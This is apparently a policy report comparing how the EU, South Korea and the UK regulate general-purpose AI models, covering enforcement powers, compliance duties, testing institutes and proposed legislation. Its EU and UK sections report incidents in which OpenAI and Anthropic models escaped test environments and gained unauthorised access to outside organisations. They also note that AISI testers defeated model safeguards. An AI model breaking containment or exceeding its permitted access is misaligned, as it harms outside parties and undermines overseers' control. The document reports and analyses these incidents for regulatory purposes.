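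This gives the AI Office someone to write to, but the developer remains responsible for its model and liable for any fine. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* quotes Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin: "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach". For a developer with no assets in Europe, losing European customers is probably the more effective threat.

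A developer can stay outside the rules by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution. But if another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, that company counts as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. A small software firm could then have to document a model it did not train.

### The powers in force since 2 August 2026

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the model duties. Christoph contrasts this with EU data protection law, which 27 national systems enforce with uneven resources and consistency. National authorities can still ask the AI Office to act, and so can companies that build on a model. The 60-member scientific panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk.

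The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal technical compliance dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers where these talks are not enough.

The mildest of those powers is the **request for information** under Article 91. The AI Office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data, model reports and other evidence. Refusing to answer or giving a misleading answer can lead to a fine, even if the model complies with the Act.

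The AI Office can then **evaluate the model** under Article 92 if the documents leave doubts about compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand source code and access through an API or other technical means.

The AI Office can then require **corrective measures** under Article 93. It can tell the developer to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. The developer may offer commitments, and the Commission can close the matter by making them legally binding. EU competition authorities often settle cases this way.

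In the most serious cases, the AI Office can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This would work well for a model that people use through the developer's own servers, but much less well for one that thousands of people have already downloaded, because the developer can take down the original file but not the copies.

The Commission can impose a fine alongside these measures. Its powers over models do not include a general requirement for approval before release.

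### What the AI Office has done so far

For the first year the AI Office had to rely on cooperation, and that could be slow. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Mythos to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. It titled them "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, found them more complicated than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

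It is not entirely clear how many companies received the requests. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post, puts the number at more than thirty. It describes two sets of requests, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The second set went mainly to developers that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training content. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

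Two incidents from the summer have since become the main test of the new powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

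On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions that the Commission later put to both companies. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

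On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which it might open that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. By 6 December 2026, the AI Office had publicly used only the mildest of its formal powers and had announced no compulsory evaluation, corrective measure or fine against a model developer.

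This pace is not unusual for the Commission. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act's duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

The Act may not cover the two incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market, and several lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

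The text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, and this wording would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exclusion also stops applying when a model goes on sale, so a company can't easily invoke it for tests on a model that Europeans can already buy. The lawyers' argument is much stronger for an unreleased model. Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, but the term means a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape from a test environment. The case may well depend on which models were involved and whether they were on sale in the EU at the time.

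### What the omnibus delayed and what it left in place

The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before the AI Office gained its powers. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. According to the preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

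The omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which classify models and set the duties on them, or Articles 88 to 94, which contain the AI Office's powers over models. It made one change to the rules on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give a code general legal validity by a formal act, and instead assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result.

Two other amendments affect model developers indirectly. The first requires developers that supply a model for a high-risk product to agree in writing with the product maker on what information, technical access and help they will provide. This will affect the maker of the hiring tool from December 2027.

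The second makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that are built by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model. When it supervises these systems, the office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It cannot enter premises when it investigates a model under Articles 91 to 93.

### Is enforcement too weak, or the burden too heavy?

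Critics who want stronger enforcement usually point first to staffing. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, less than half of Pour Demain's figure. The omnibus adds a promise of "adequate resources", subject to the same budget procedure. It also gives the office more systems to supervise.

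According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen replied that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency supports them. The office can also call on the scientific panel. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for firm enforcement, suggests concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models. That is a sensible use of a small team and may be enough for reading reports and asking follow-up questions.

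Checking whether the reports are true takes far more work. In an open letter in November 2026, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including compute figures and evaluation results. The AI Office has started to seek expert advice on evaluating models with systemic risk, including through a workshop, but this is still far from independent testing of frontier models.

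Political pressure may limit enforcement as much as staff numbers do. In July, the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, and President Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatening retaliation. Most of the developers with duties under Article 55 are American, so any large fine under the AI Act could provoke the same response.

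The Commission's own publications give some support to the complaint that the standards are vague. Its report on who is responsible for risk inside a company appeared more than a year after the code, and it explains that the text on allocating responsibilities needed the most clarification. Defenders can reply that precise rules become outdated, as the compute thresholds have. A July 2025 list of approved hacking tests would be of little use for testing the models of December 2026. This is a good reason to leave the choice of tests open, but a weaker one for letting each developer decide how much risk to the public is acceptable.

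Some critics see industry influence in that choice. During the drafting, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the experts held dedicated workshops with model developers, while most other participants had far less access. The Commission argues that independent experts wrote the code, and that nobody can write workable testing rules without consulting the people who run the tests. Both points can be true, though the final code kept several provisions that developers had reason to resist, including outside evaluation in many cases, and Meta found it too demanding to sign.

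Businesses have mostly complained about the burden. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. They got a delay of 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems but none for models, and Mistral still signed the code. Fixed costs such as documentation are a greater burden for a company of Mistral's size than for Google, although the code lets smaller developers comply in simpler ways. But few European companies train frontier models. Many more build products on other companies' models, and Article 53 mainly gives them information that suppliers might otherwise withhold.

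The fear that Europeans will get new models late is harder to assess. Companies have held AI products back from the EU. In 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features there and blamed the Digital Markets Act, and Meta withheld a model that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both decisions came before the AI Act's model duties applied, so they are not clear evidence that those duties delay releases. The long wait for Mythos isn't either, since Anthropic was restricting access to that model everywhere.

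## South Korea: a framework law with a grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act is an industrial policy as well as a set of rules. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. KLRI (2026), the state institute that translates Korean statutes, lists seventeen articles on support for the industry, including start-ups, data centres, training data and overseas expansion. Only six, Articles 31 to 36, set out what companies must do. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) describes the act as a mixture of a European model that stresses fundamental rights and an American one that stresses industry, with more weight on industry.

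Amendments since then have mostly added support for AI. One set, in force since 21 July 2026, encourages public bodies to adopt AI. Another, which passed in October, requires government projects to use AI Hub, a public platform, to share the training data they produce, according to 이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*.

### The act, the decree, the notices and the guidelines

The act leaves most of the detail to a presidential decree and ministerial notices, which bind companies, and to guidelines, which only advise them. For example, Article 32 of the act creates the safety duty for high-performance models but leaves the compute threshold to the decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ operations and adds the two conditions described earlier. A notice from the Ministry of Science and ICT is meant to specify how developers count those operations and report incidents, and guidelines suggest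 methods for assessing risk.

The ministry released the safety guidelines on 22 January 2026, the day the act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* (2026). The president had signed the decree only the day before, although companies had been able to read drafts since September 2025. The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the Business Software Alliance sent the ministry its comments, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026).

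Companies therefore had duties under Article 32 for at least seven months before they had a binding text on how to carry them out.

### Transparency and high-impact uses

The transparency duties in Article 31 apply to the most companies. According to 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a company must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI. It must also mark generated output as AI-made, with a clearer notice for sound, images and video that people could mistake for real. The company can put the advance notice in its terms of use, in a manual or on the screen. It needs no notice if the use of AI is obvious or if it uses the AI only for internal work.

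The high-impact duties depend on what a product does. Article 33 requires a company to check before launch whether its product is high-impact. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, describes the ministry's two-step test. The product must serve a purpose on the act's list, such as hiring, lending or health care, and must also have a serious effect. The factors in the ministry's guidelines are how widely, how severely and how often the AI could cause harm, and how far a person really takes part in the decision.

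Software that scores and ranks job applicants would probably pass the second step, even if a manager approves every ranking without reading it. Software that corrects spelling mistakes in CVs probably wouldn't. A company that is still unsure can ask the ministry for a ruling, but waiting for it could delay a launch.

For a high-impact product, Article 34 requires:

- a plan for managing risks
- a way to explain the AI's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as is technically possible
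- measures to protect users
- human oversight
- documents that show what the company has done

The ministry's guideline, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, includes a template for the documents, a checklist and a worked example for hiring. Article 35 requires companies only to try to assess the effect on fundamental rights, but public bodies must give preference to products that come with an assessment.

A single model can lead to duties under all three headings. Suppose the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model described earlier offers it as a chatbot, and other companies build the hiring tool, the coding assistant and the medical app on it. The model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

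| Company | Transparency (Article 31) | High-performance safety (Article 32) | High-impact use (Articles 33 to 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with its own chatbot | Yes | Yes, if the model meets the other two conditions | Not for general conversation |
| Maker of the hiring tool | Yes | Not for an unmodified model | Yes, if the tool ranks or rejects applicants |
| Maker of the coding assistant | Yes, unless the use of AI is obvious | Not for an unmodified model | No |
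| Maker of the medical app | Yes | Not for an unmodified model | Probably, if the app is a medical device |

If the developer sold its own hiring tool, it would have all three sets of duties at once.

### The high-performance duties step by step

The developer must first identify the model's risks across its whole life cycle, from the choice of training data to use by customers. The draft notice defines a risk by the likelihood and potential severity of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights. For a model good at hacking, the risks might include theft of the model file before release and customers using the model to carry out attacks.

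The developer then assesses and reduces each risk, and could use the same tests and safeguards as under the EU's code. As under the code, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, but Article 32 does not require it to write down that level or to hold back a model that exceeds it.

The next step is a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Under the draft notice, the developer reports an incident to the ministry in three stages. The last report covers the cause, the damage and a plan to prevent a repeat.

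Finally, the developer files the results of this work with the minister. According to Baker Botts, an earlier draft gave companies three months to file after confirmation that the duties applied, and one month after a material change or a new risk, with yearly filings after that. On that timetable, Koreans could have been using the model for weeks before the ministry received the first filing. An EU developer must normally send its model report by the day of release.

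The draft notice also covers any company whose "substantial modification" turns someone else's model into a high-performance one. BSA objects that this could place the whole burden on the company that knows least about the model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and has no duties under Article 32. A customer then trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 2 percent more, which takes the total past 10²⁶. If the ministry considered the change substantial, the original developer would still have no duties, but the customer would have to assess risks from the original training without having seen the training data or test results.

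The objection is sound, and the EU avoids this problem by requiring anyone who modifies a model to document only their own changes. The problem should be rare, however. For a model with 500 billion parameters, an extra 2 × 10²⁴ operations means training on nearly 700 billion more tokens, far more than in ordinary fine-tuning. But the draft doesn't define "substantial modification" or the "substantial contribution" to performance that determines which operations count, so a company near the threshold can't be sure whether the rule applies to it.

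### Foreign companies and their representatives

Cooley notes that the act applies to AI from abroad if it affects users or the market in South Korea. A US developer can therefore have duties under the act without an office in Seoul.

To give the ministry someone to deal with, Article 36 requires certain foreign companies with no address or place of business in the country to appoint a domestic representative. Under the decree, a company must do so if it meets any one of three tests:

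- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $670 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

The representative files the Article 32 results, asks the ministry for rulings on whether a product is high-impact, and helps with the high-impact duties. If the representative breaks the act while doing this work, the law treats the violation as the foreign company's own.

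In December 2025, BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)에 관한 의견서* (2025) objected to the use of worldwide revenue. The complaint has some force, because a large software company with a handful of Korean customers would have to appoint a representative, but the expense would be small for a company of that size. It matters more for safety that a young foreign laboratory with a powerful model, little revenue and fewer than a million daily Korean users needs no representative, although the act's duties still apply to it. The EU requires developers of any size to appoint a representative unless its open-source exemption covers them.

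### The suspension of fines

In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) announced that it would suspend fines for at least one year after the act took effect. It has also suspended most of its fact-finding investigations, with exceptions for serious cases such as deaths or grave violations of human rights. The grace period therefore runs until at least 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it. The act's duties still apply during this period, so a company that ignored Article 34 throughout 2026 was breaking the law, though it probably faced no investigation.

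The ministry has spent the year giving advice instead. By September its help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Even after the ministry published detailed guidelines, companies were still confused about how to label AI-made content and how to tell whether a product was high-impact.

The act will remain lenient after the suspension ends. It allows fines of at most about $20,000, and only for failing to give users advance notice that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required representative, or disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that never assessed its model's risks could be fined only if the ministry discovered the breach and issued an order, and the developer then ignored it.

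### Which models the safety duties have reached

When the act took effect, Korean officials believed that no existing model, domestic or foreign, met the criteria for high-performance AI. However, xAI's Grok 4 appeared to meet the compute condition, since Epoch AI had estimated that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The officials presumably relied on the other two conditions or did not trust the estimate. In November 2026, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) listed the three conditions without naming any model that met them. A developer may have filed results privately, since the act does not make filings public, but the public evidence suggests that the duties have so far applied to few models or none.

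South Korea's AI Safety Institute could help check such filings. It opened on 27 November 2024, six months after the Seoul AI summit, and Article 12 of the act gives it a legal basis. Its head, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that the institute had assessed models from a government programme to develop Korean foundation models, and had taken part in checks at the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI into use. He said it had also studied the safety of AI agents with a research body in Singapore.

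The institute's work in Korean is useful because a model can respond safely to a question in English but unsafely to the same question in Korean. A foreign laboratory that tests mainly in English might miss the difference.

But the institute can't demand access to a model, whereas the EU's AI Office can order a developer to open its model for evaluation. Kim said that companies don't give the institute access just because it wants to test a model, and that it would need diplomacy and new rules to get access before release. The institute also can't approve or stop a release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide how to use it.

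Kim's plans for the institute mostly concern incidents and shared facilities. The institute has asked the government for a test site, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. It also plans to open a website in early 2027 where people can report harm from AI. On 12 November, the institute and the ministry recruited 80 volunteers to report faults, which the institute will check and pass on to the companies concerned.

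### Was South Korea first?

The dates do not support officials' description of the safety duties for frontier models as a "world-first legislative step", though Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported more narrowly that South Korea was the first country to set such requirements formally. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, before the Korean act, and its duties for models with systemic risk took effect on 2 August 2025, more than five months before Article 32. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks before South Korea's. The EU was also ahead on enforcement, as its power to fine model developers began in August 2026, during the Korean suspension.

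Calling South Korea the "first country" is defensible only because the EU is not a country and California is a US state. Even so, the EU's rules already bound developers in 27 countries.

South Korea has a stronger claim to be ahead of the EU on high-impact uses. Its duties for hiring, lending and medical products have applied since January 2026, while the EU has postponed its equivalent duties. For now, the maker of the hiring tool has more specific legal duties in South Korea than in the EU, though neither is likely to fine it.

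### Too heavy or too weak?

The government defends the act as the minimum needed. In April 2025 the minister of science and ICT reaffirmed a policy of minimum regulation, according to the US government's International Trade Administration (2025). The current minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has argued that South Korea has no room to slow down and should aim for responsible development instead, according to 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). The government's reasoning is that Korean developers are trying to catch up with American and Chinese ones, and that early, heavy rules would hurt them most.

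That description fits the act well for model developers, because the compute threshold exempts nearly all of them and the fines are small. It fits less well for companies that make products, because the transparency and high-impact duties have no compute threshold. A start-up with a hiring tool therefore has much the same paperwork as a large company, with fewer people to do it.

Industry groups mainly complain that the rules are vague and apply to the wrong companies. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wanted the transparency duties to fall on the businesses that deploy AI, not its developers, because deployers decide how people encounter it. The Business Software Alliance makes a more serious objection, that companies might have to report quite minor errors as incidents. The Korean constitution protects many fundamental rights, including equality, privacy, property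 and free choice of occupation, so this could happen if an incident means that any identified risk to those rights has become real. The alliance warns that companies could respond by identifying fewer risks.

That is a good argument for a clear severity threshold, such as death, serious injury or major damage to property. It is a weaker argument for the alliance's other request, that the ministry postpone the notice until it has finished revising the act. The ministry would use the notice to define the terms the alliance finds unclear. Postponing it might save companies from preparing twice but would prolong the uncertainty they complain about.

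Other critics think the act has too little force, and the suspension, the small fines and the institute's lack of access all support that view. Some of this criticism comes from groups that want lighter rules overall. ITIF, which opposes the compute threshold and much of the high-impact paperwork, also wants the institute to test AI products already in use, monitor failures and publish what it finds. This would give the public more evidence about real products than risk management plans would. The institute would still need access to the models, or at least to the products.

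Korean civil society groups object most to how the act treats people who are affected by AI but do not use it themselves. Soon after the act took effect, Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, and three other groups pointed out that the "users" it protects are often hospitals, banks and public bodies. They also criticised it for banning no uses of AI and for treating systems more leniently when a person is involved in the decision. An earlier report on AI in South Korea, published by APC (2025), a network of digital rights groups, raises concerns about privacy and consent for such people, citing systems that monitor older people's health and systems that look for welfare fraud.

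This criticism is hard to answer in the case of the rejected job applicant, because the tool's maker owes its explanations to the employer. The applicant has some protection under South Korea's data protection law, which, as 양 notes, gives people rights over automated decisions. But the main rights to refuse such a decision or demand an explanation apply only when it is fully automated, so an employer can avoid them by having a recruiter make the final choice. According to 김, critics at a Seoul seminar in November 2026 also said that the act lacked adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible and compensating victims when an AI agent causes an accident.

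### Proposed changes

In response to several of these complaints, members of the National Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would have developers add machine-readable labels to AI-made content and service companies add visible ones, which would partly meet CCIA's objection. Another would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns tasks or manages workers after they are hired. A third would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance.

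The most important bill for general-purpose models would let the government designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. If the final text does not tie designation to compute, the government could designate a dangerous model below the compute threshold, as the Commission already can in the EU.

The ministry is preparing its own revision. In March it set up a study group of about 50 people from universities, industry and civil society, according to *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026). A smaller group began drafting in September, the article reports, and may offer two versions of a provision where members disagree sharply. The study group was expected to consider whether compute is still a suitable test, whether Article 32 should apply to models or to systems, and who should bear the duties.

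The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of 2026. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates policy across government, decided that ministries should normally amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and security, which the act excludes, will get a separate law.

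The minimum suspension ends on 22 January 2027, when the revision may still be unfinished. If so, the ministry could either start enforcing duties it expects to rewrite or extend the suspension, which would leave the act without routine enforcement for a second year.

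## The United Kingdom: general principles, sector regulators and testing by agreement

The United Kingdom has no statute on general-purpose models, so developers there have no duties like those in Article 55 of the EU AI Act or Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act.

### Five principles and the laws behind them

The Conservative government of the day set out five principles in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Regulators apply them through laws they already enforce, as in these examples:

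| Principle | Aim | Existing law a regulator might use |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | AI works reliably, and someone manages its risks | Medical device rules |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | People know when AI is in use and can get an explanation | Data protection law |
| Fairness | AI does not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights | Equality Act 2010 |
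| Accountability and governance | Identifiable people answer for what the AI does | Rules on senior managers in banks |
| Contestability and redress | People can challenge a harmful decision | Data protection rights over automated decisions |

In February 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish plans for applying the principles. The white paper had suggested that a later law might require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but Parliament has not yet passed one.

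The medicines regulator, the MHRA, published its plan in April 2024. Suppose the medical app described earlier tells women with symptoms of a heart attack that they are probably anxious, because its underlying model learned to discount women's accounts. The relevant principle is safety. The MHRA must first establish that the app is a medical device, which it is if the maker sells it for diagnosis. The maker must then register the app, show that it meets legal safety and performance requirements, and report serious incidents. If the reports reveal the fault, the MHRA can demand the maker's test data, order the maker to fix the app, or suspend sales.

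The MHRA needs no AI statute to do any of this, and it could do the same to the maker of a faulty thermometer. The check before sale is the weak point, because makers of devices in the lowest risk class certify their own products. The MHRA said in its plan that it would move many AI products out of that class.

These powers apply to the app's maker, which can add a filter or switch to another model. The MHRA can't make the developer of the original model retrain it, so the hiring tool built on that model keeps the fault.

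### Why a model can have no regulator

Suppose the model is also good at breaking into computer networks, and its developer sells access to any business that wants it. The MHRA has no role, because the model is not a medical device. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms, and the developer isn't one. Ofcom enforces online safety law against search engines and services where users share content, which can include a chatbot but not the model behind it. The data protection regulator can act if the developer misuses personal data, and the competition regulator can act if it misleads consumers or abuses its market power. None of these regulators is responsible for deciding whether the model's hacking ability makes it too dangerous to release.

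A regulator with a partial remit can still affect how a model is developed. In 2024 Meta paused its plan to train models on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after questions from the data protection regulator, and resumed only after making it easier for users to object. But the regulator was concerned with whose posts Meta used, and had no power to ask what the finished model could do.

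The UK's existing cybersecurity regulations protect operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some digital service providers, as a minister explained in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. It was unclear whether an update to those regulations would cover language models. In August 2026 Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to find out whether the term "relevant digital service" included large language models and chatbots, according to UK Parliament's *Running list of all amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

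Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the same problem in human rights law. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the legal landscape as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. The committee also concluded that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often in a worse position to find or prevent a fault. For example, the hospital that buys the medical app may be liable for a bias it could not have detected.

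### How AISI gets models and tests them

The government set up AISI in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park AI summit, where leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the institute couldn't get some developers' models for those tests in 2024. A committee of MPs asked the next government to name the companies that had refused.

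Access has improved since then. In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, including with Anthropic on Mythos, according to Westminster Brief. "Engaged with" could mean less than a full test. In October the AI minister, Narayan, said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that ministers had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He confirmed that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His statement suggests that the arrangement depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies.

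AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. Its testers usually start by measuring what a model can do, for example by giving it tools and a replica of a company's network and seeing how far in it gets. They then try to defeat the safeguards meant to stop customers from using such abilities. In the autumn of 2026, two OpenAI systems beat AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026).

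AISI gives its detailed findings to the developer, which can then fix weaknesses before release, and makes only some of them public. It has published reports on individual models, some jointly with its American counterpart, and offers its testing software, Inspect, for free. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pooled results from more than 30 models. The testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

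AISI also advises ministers directly. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter AISI had sent him the day before (reproduced in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development", and that nobody knew how far this would go.

AISI can't compel a company to hand over a model, disclose an incident or act on a finding. If its testers concluded that a model could shut down a hospital's network and the developer disagreed, AISI could warn ministers and help the National Cyber Security Centre prepare, but the developer could still release the model. After the OpenAI escape of July 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked the AI minister in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance*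 (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

### The frontier bill

Labour had promised to replace those commitments with law. Its 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government said it would seek to legislate in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned laws. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would follow in 2025. It would have made the voluntary testing agreements binding and given AISI more independence from ministers.

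The government never published the bill. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay close to the new Trump administration. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include it. In a Lords debate the following month, one peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" to do the same for AI safety, and attributed this to a fear of impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

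That summer Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister. The new government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the bill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attends cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. This brings AI policy closer to the prime minister, but no department has taken over responsibility for the promised bill.

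Ministers then gave mixed signals. In September the government warned that current rules might not be enough as AI became more capable, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In a letter to MPs a week later, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Yet at the Labour conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). The UK lacked the energy and data centres to build it, he said, and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

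John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed works risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but no law forbids the training itself. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. The supposed ban would not affect the usual case, a model trained in California and sold to British customers.

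### The committee's ten gaps

MPs made the most detailed case for legislation in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on the 18th, found ten gaps in the UK's framework:

1. no definition of acceptable harms and levels of risk
2. no statutory power to get access to models
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
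4. too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory incident reporting
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The first gap affects several of the others. If the government could halt a deployment but had never said how much risk was acceptable, each decision would start an argument about what the standard should be. The EU has largely left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

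The fourth gap covers the incidents of July 2026, which happened during testing. Here the committee would go further than the EU's rules clearly do. The eighth gap mainly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. The committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released. British law could restrict their use by British companies, but not by a criminal abroad.

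The committee doubts that any single measure would be enough and proposes five approaches that may need to work together. They are targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights with remedies, criminal offences for misusing models, and international co-operation, including a convention on AI safety. The committee asks the government for a strategy explaining how these would fit with existing law.

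The duty to prevent harm is the biggest departure from current policy. It would resemble British workplace safety law, under which employers must do what is reasonably practicable to protect people. Such a duty can cover dangers that legislators didn't think to list, which is useful when models change every few months. But developers would have trouble knowing in advance how much testing was enough, and the courts might take years to settle the question.

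### The clause in the cyber bill

The government has also sought some powers over AI companies through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the regulations on essential services. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) page, the government introduced the bill in November 2025, the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee examined it in early September. As introduced, the bill did not mention frontier models. It lets regulators designate a company as a "critical supplier" if it supplies an essential service directly and its failure could seriously disrupt that service.

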